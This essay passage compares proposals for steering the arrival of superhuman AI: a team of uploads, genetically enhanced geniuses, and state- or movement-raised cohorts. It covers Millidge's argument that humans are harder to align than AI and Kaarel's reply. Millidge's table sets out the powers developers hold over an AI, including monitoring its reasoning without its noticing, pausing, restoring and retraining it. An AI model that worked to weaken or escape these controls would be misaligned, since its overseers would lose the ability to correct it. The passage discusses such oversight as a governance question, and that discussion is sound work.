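He offers a useful test for choosing trustees. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superhuman AI and honestly feared getting it wrong, and then tries to follow it himself. He would not tell them to consult only Muslims, so he should not consult only people like himself. Wyeth's second batch does badly on this test, because a rationalist would hardly accept a Catholic project that filled its second batch with Catholics, however competent they were.

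People might accept a team of uploads with narrower powers. Wyeth told Dai that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone on Earth, which nearly everyone would want whatever their religion. The team could work on the technical problem, have the power to block dangerous projects but not to make other laws, and stop running on a fixed date. Dai's worry about atheists would matter much less if the team had so little say over how people live. But someone outside the team would have to switch it off on that date, even if the uploads argued that the danger had not passed. That would probably be the government or company that owned the computers, which might prefer to keep the team running for its own purposes.

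## Plans to raise a generation of enhanced humans

Enhanced humans could do the narrow job of making AI safe without anyone's brain being destroyed for a scan, and they would age and retire like everyone else. Two plans would create people more capable than almost anyone who has ever lived, partly to do this job. Under both, these people are expected to keep ordinary human values.

### People one or two steps beyond Einstein

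*If Anyone Builds It* proposes "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to see the world safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. They would have to be clever enough to notice when their own ideas were wrong, which most scientists learn only when an experiment fails. It argues that they would pose no major "human alignment" problem because their brains and emotions would be built like everyone else's. The plan requires that they start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. *If Anyone Builds It* also acknowledges that people could reasonably fear a power grab.

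The first two conditions suit adults much better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic, and a child conceived with an engineered genome gets the whole enhancement at once. But Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing the genes in adult brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations, even on optimistic assumptions, because many genes have already had their effect by adulthood and the edits would miss many cells. So the organisers would probably have to raise many enhanced children and, once they had grown up, pick those who turned out kind. They would then have the same argument as Wyeth's organisers about who counts as good.

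Benson-Tilsen's own goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average in their ability to solve hard problems. On the IQ scale that would be 205, though no test can measure it. If ability follows a bell curve that far out, about one person in 780 billion would reach this level by chance. Only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has reached it.

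His published arithmetic does not get the average child there. He supposes ten standard deviations of selection on a genetic score that has a correlation of about one-third with IQ, which gives

10 × ⅓ ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

or 50 IQ points. The rest would have to come from luck and from everything the score misses. Those other influences have a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/9), or about 0.94, so a child would need to be (7 − 3.3) / 0.94 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations lucky. About one child in 20,000 would be. A million such children would include around 50 people at the target. With a score that explained 19 per cent of the variation in IQ, like the one Nucleus has presented, about one child in 600 would reach it.

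So the plan needs either much better scores or very many children. The second option would involve far more families than a crack team would, so the values carried forward should be more varied.

In the discussion of *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that IQ "can't be safely pushed way outside the human range". His goal of seven standard deviations above the mean is just about consistent with this. On a bell curve, the ablest of 100 billion people would be at about 6.7, so seven is only slightly outside that range.

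### Filling the gaps in an emulation

Benson-Tilsen expects much more value drift from emulation than from enhancement. He thinks the regions below the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have a particularly large role in values and are harder to model because their tissue is more varied. Researchers would copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation work. In a child, normal growth and an ordinary childhood fill in those details.

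The link between these regions and values is plausible but loose. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), which sorted the cells of the mouse brain into 5,322 types by their gene activity, hypothesizes that the lower part of the brain mainly handles survival, including feeding and reproduction, while the upper part handles learning and cognition. A woman's attachment to her children may well depend on the lower part, and her opinion of the tax system presumably depends more on the cortex.

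There is better evidence that the tissue is more varied. In the mouse atlas, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most cell types, although the cortex and closely related structures fill 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major structure. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* reports "remarkably high" diversity in the same three regions. *A multi-regional human brain atlas of chromatin accessibility and gene expression* reports large differences in gene activity among areas below the cortex, but only limited differences across most of the cortex. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that the most varied group of human neurons is most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain.

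But the pattern has exceptions. *A single-cell multi-omic atlas spanning the adult rhesus macaque brain* found that neurons vary widely in the cortex but are fairly uniform in the striatum, which is central to reward and habit. The mouse hypothalamus has many cell types, but they differ less from one another than cortical types do, so modellers might be able to treat several of them alike.

Modellers already have to fill gaps. *Connectomes* (2026) explains that a wiring map does not record whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Modellers infer the effect from the chemical a neuron probably releases and estimate the strength from the number of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that they also mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts the activity of whole circuits. Neuromodulation has a large part in mood and motivation.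 However, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that although one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, recordings from a small share of the neurons can determine which is right. Modellers would therefore have less to guess if a volunteer had let researchers record her brain before death.

Nobody has emulated a person, so nobody knows whether wrong guesses would change a person's values. One reason to worry is that values are harder to test than abilities. Builders could easily check whether an emulated mathematician still proves theorems, but it would be harder to check whether she still loves her sister as much, and her employer might not care. Builders would then correct errors in ability but not errors in values.

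The claim about children has a far longer record behind it, since every human so far has developed from a genome and a childhood. But none of them had a genome engineered for 50 extra IQ points, and children who did might not have ordinary childhoods. Writing as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen speculates that very bright children without enough peers turn to ambitious projects they can pursue alone, such as AI. He thinks having many more children like them would help.

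He is probably right that a child with small enhancements would drift less than an emulation, but the comparison is less clear for large enhancements. An emulation's friends could at least compare it with the person they knew before the upload, but nobody can compare an enhanced child with the child she would otherwise have been.

### Millidge's case against enhanced humans

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He imagines mass-producing them using eggs and sperm made from other cells, heavy selection and editing, and artificial wombs. His rough guess is that each child would cost $100,000, so $1 trillion, about what companies spend on AI data centres, would pay for 10 million children. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the first children another 20 to grow up.

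His argument has four premises:

1. Society would come to depend on enhanced people's decisions, so it would need them to care about everyone else.
2. Humans have selfish drives for power and status. Clever ones can plot and deceive, and power tends to make people worse.
3. Developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a child.
4. Human values do not depend on having a human brain. People learn most of their morality through culture and language, and so can an AI.

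The third premise does most of the work. Millidge compares the two kinds of mind on six points:

| What developers can do with an AI | The position with an enhanced child |
|---|---|
| Know how it learns and what its training rewards | Nobody knows how brains learn values, or how genes shape them in detail |
| Monitor its reasoning without its noticing | Scanners pick up very little, and people notice them |
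| Choose what it learns from | Children find things out for themselves and often reject what adults tell them |
| Pause it, restore an earlier version or test several versions | A life runs only once |
| Retrain or edit it directly | Tools for changing a brain are crude |
| Align one model and copy it | Every child is different |

He concludes that anyone who can't align an AI with all these advantages has no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

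This would follow if children and AIs began equally far from good values. Advocates of enhancement say they don't, and the fourth premise is Millidge's answer. He points out that language models already understand contemporary morality well. But a model can describe kindness without being kind, so this shows only that moral knowledge can be passed on through language. Family studies measure why people differ, so they can't show whether some basic motives that almost everyone shares, such as concern for their own children, need a human brain.

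Millidge's claim that human values are unlikely to stay fixed is better supported. Earlier societies would have seen much of today's morality as a decline, and he sees no reason why the values of enhanced or ordinary people should stop changing. This fits the survey evidence on cohort replacement.

Each power in the left-hand column of Millidge's table lets an owner decide what the mind will want. An upload's owner would have most of these powers too, since they could restore, test and copy the upload and choose its surroundings, even without understanding how its brain learns. This would make an upload safer than an enhanced child by Millidge's standard, but the same powers would let a few owners replace everyone else's values with their own.

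Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, since it could not delete them. One reader thought 10 per cent was too high but 1 per cent was acceptable, because the other enhanced people could deal with them. In Millidge's yearly cohort of 10 million, 1 per cent would be 100,000 people, with 9.9 million equally clever people to restrain them.

### Kaarel's reply

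The blogger Kaarel replied to Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. The note lists advantages of improving human capabilities without weighing them against those of AI.

Kaarel's main argument is that somewhat modified humans, growing up in somewhat modified societies, should have pretty good values. Humans who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, and a being's values change fairly smoothly with how it is made. An AI would differ much more from the people whose values everyone hopes to preserve.

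Kaarel also gives social reasons. Enhanced people would grow up in different families, schools and nations, and nobody would control them all. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, so it would be awkward for them to ruin the environment for other people. A law that stopped clever swindlers from taking property from an enhanced child's family could also protect the Amish. And because humans are expensive to raise, ordinary people could keep useful jobs for a long time, unlike the lawyers in Hanson's story, whose rival can be copied overnight.

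With these reasons, Kaarel answers Millidge partly by rejecting his standard, which is that somebody should be able to make sure the new minds behave well. Nobody has that much control over ordinary children, and Kaarel is glad that nobody would have it over enhanced ones either. Millidge's fourth premise supports Kaarel here, because if people learn their values mostly from culture, children raised in many cultures will carry many cultures' values whatever their IQ.

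But a human future may leave out most humans' values. Kaarel imagines enhanced people founding a state, building a huge dome over it and killing everyone outside. He calls this very bad but says it would still be "a human future", and that this matters. It would preserve love, ambition and mathematics but wipe out nearly every religion and political tradition on Earth, so it would fail almost completely on representativeness.

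The reader who was content with 1 per cent of sociopaths also said he would happily hand the future to about ten clones of himself, enhanced by two to four standard deviations. He would give each clone different edits so that they would not all share the same flaw. That is a sensible precaution against bad edits, but the clones would still effectively have a single genetic source. Their convictions would vary more than those of ten copies of an upload, especially if they grew up in ten countries, but they would all have his temperament or something near it.

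### Similar values at seven standard deviations

Kaarel's premise says that a small change in a person should bring a small change in values. It doesn't limit how far values can move after many small changes. Among siblings in the Minnesota study, each extra standard deviation of IQ went with political views 0.26 standard deviations further left. If this held all the way to Benson-Tilsen's target, the shift would be

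7 × 0.26 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

and about 97 per cent of these people would stand to the left of today's average person. At his 50-point gain, the figure would be about 80 per cent. The real numbers could be quite different, because the link might weaken or reverse at high levels. But a weak and perfectly smooth relationship is enough to produce a group whose politics are very unlike everyone else's.

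More data from the existing population would not help much. If researchers tested half a million people, they could expect about 16 to score more than four standard deviations above average and probably none to score above five. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of ways in which enhancement might make AI more dangerous, Benson-Tilsen includes the objection that nobody understands the extremes of mental ability. If enhanced people shared some strong and unexpected tendency, it would have large effects on the world. (He says he does not actually believe many of the arguments on the list as he states them, though some give him pause.)

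The most brilliant people in history offer a little evidence about what enhanced humans might value. If Anyone Builds It takes Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann as its reference points. Einstein campaigned for world government and the control of nuclear weapons, while von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. Both were recognisably human, as Kaarel would expect, but teams of people like each of them might have given governments opposite advice on whether to start a nuclear war.

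The safest test would be to enhance people gradually. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* points out that clinics could begin with a few edits, or one transplanted chromosome, and do more as the techniques improved. Suppose each generation gained two standard deviations, and society waited to see how that generation turned out before going further. Reaching seven standard deviations would take four generations, or about a century, and the halt to AI development would have to last that long. If governments could manage only 30 or 40 years, they would have to rely on the first cohort, whose values nobody could have checked in advance.

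### Who would have the children

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone. He thinks reserving it for morally good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. Parents already use related methods to protect their children's health, which gives the public a strong claim to equal access. He also considers open access the harder case to defend, so a defence that succeeds there is more convincing. These are good reasons to want open access or to assume it in an argument, but they don't make it likely.

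Writing as tsvibt, he says that enhancement would spread power only if it were widely available. Otherwise, "a morally deviating minority" might capture it and escape everyone else's control.

Price is one obstacle. A comment on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, evidently by Benson-Tilsen, gives a guess of $5,000 to $25,000 for the eventual price of a strongly enhanced embryo, assuming sensible regulation and no monopolies. It proposes government vouchers that leave the genetic choices to parents. Covering the roughly 130 million children born each year would cost $650 billion to $3.3 trillion annually. Rich countries could afford this for their own citizens, but in the poorest countries even $5,000 is several years' average income.

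When a reader of *The principle of genomic liberty* raised this gap between countries, Benson-Tilsen agreed that a significant gap would almost certainly appear, but he hopes it would be temporary. He reasons that few parents would use the technology until they could see healthy, capable children, and people everywhere would see them at about the same time. Gains also have a ceiling, so latecomers should be able to catch up. The reader worried less about whether the technology would spread than about how much resentment would build up first.

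The law is another obstacle. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* reports that more than 40 countries formally prohibit altering the genes of future generations, and the group warns of a new era of eugenics. The first strongly enhanced children would therefore be born in places that allowed it, to parents willing to ignore a lot of disapproval.

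*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that such parents could also be unusually overconfident, hostile to regulation, or inclined to enlist their children in their own causes. The children might form a close community, make the same mistakes as one another, and fail to correct them. If other people persecuted them, they might stop caring about society.

Ordinary inheritance would dilute some of this. Suppose the first parents were one standard deviation above average in their distrust of rules, and their children kept half that distance, roughly as children do with party affiliation. About 69 per cent of the children would distrust rules more than average, compared with 50 per cent of children in general. The grandchildren would be closer still to the average. But the first cohort might hold most of the influential jobs in science and government for 40 years, and could make lasting decisions before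 later cohorts gained similar influence.

### A state that raises its own cohort

A government could fund the technology itself before it became widely available. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a commenter, evidently Benson-Tilsen, estimates that strong methods might be technically possible within five to ten years for about $200 million to $1 billion. Many governments and some individuals could afford that. Another reader suggests doing the research in a small country with good laboratories and a hands-off government.

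Governments have wanted to control heredity before. Benson-Tilsen's *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* describes the eugenics movement, which in the first half of the twentieth century had supporters from socialists to reactionaries and led to hundreds of thousands of forced or pressured sterilisations. Some eugenicists wanted a stronger population for war and international competition. Others wanted hereditary classes, each with traits suited to its role.

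A modern state could select for loyalty as well as intelligence. Suppose it had a genetic score for obedience that explained just 5 per cent of the variation and was unrelated to the score for intelligence. If it divided its ten standard deviations of selection evenly between the two, it would get 10/√2, or about 7.1, on each. The average child would gain

7.1 × ⅓ ≈ 2.4 standard deviations of intelligence

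7.1 × √0.05 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations of obedience

The child would gain 35 IQ points instead of 50, but would be more obedient than about 94 per cent of people today. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and Benson-Tilsen expects personality to be harder to predict than IQ. Still, with methods this strong, a regime could make children considerably more obedient without giving up much intelligence.

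The state could also raise the children together in its own schools. Family studies found that growing up in a shared home has a modest influence on people's values as adults, but the people studied had left home to live in a free society. A closed academy that led straight into government service might have a stronger and more lasting influence.

Even so, the state would face the difficulties in Millidge's table. It could not read the children's minds or restart the ones who turned against it, and it would wait about 20 years to learn whether its obedience score worked. The Ottoman Empire had similar trouble without any genetics. It took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as the sultan's soldiers, the Janissaries. In 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II. A cohort much cleverer than its supervisors would be even harder to control.

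A religious or political movement could raise a cohort of enhanced children by persuading its members to take part. It might run its own clinic, recommend the same donors and traits to all members, and educate the children itself. This would not clearly violate Benson-Tilsen's principle of genomic liberty, because each couple would be choosing freely. His essay on eugenics calls for parents to choose carefully and independently, but officials enforcing a law could hardly tell whether a devoted member had chosen independently.

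Most of his other safeguards guard against central control. He wants open science, laws against monopolies, privacy for parents and special attention to what the children say. He would also rather see the technology developed in the United States than in Russia, because he expects Americans to work out a liberal version and share it. A regime that wanted its own cohort would ignore these norms, and open science would also give it the methods.

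But open science would also give them to everyone else, which is probably the best protection against such a regime. Ten thousand loyal geniuses would matter much less if millions of other families had equally gifted children. The danger would be greatest if a secret programme started ten years before the rest of the world, because its graduates could use those years to stop anyone from catching up.
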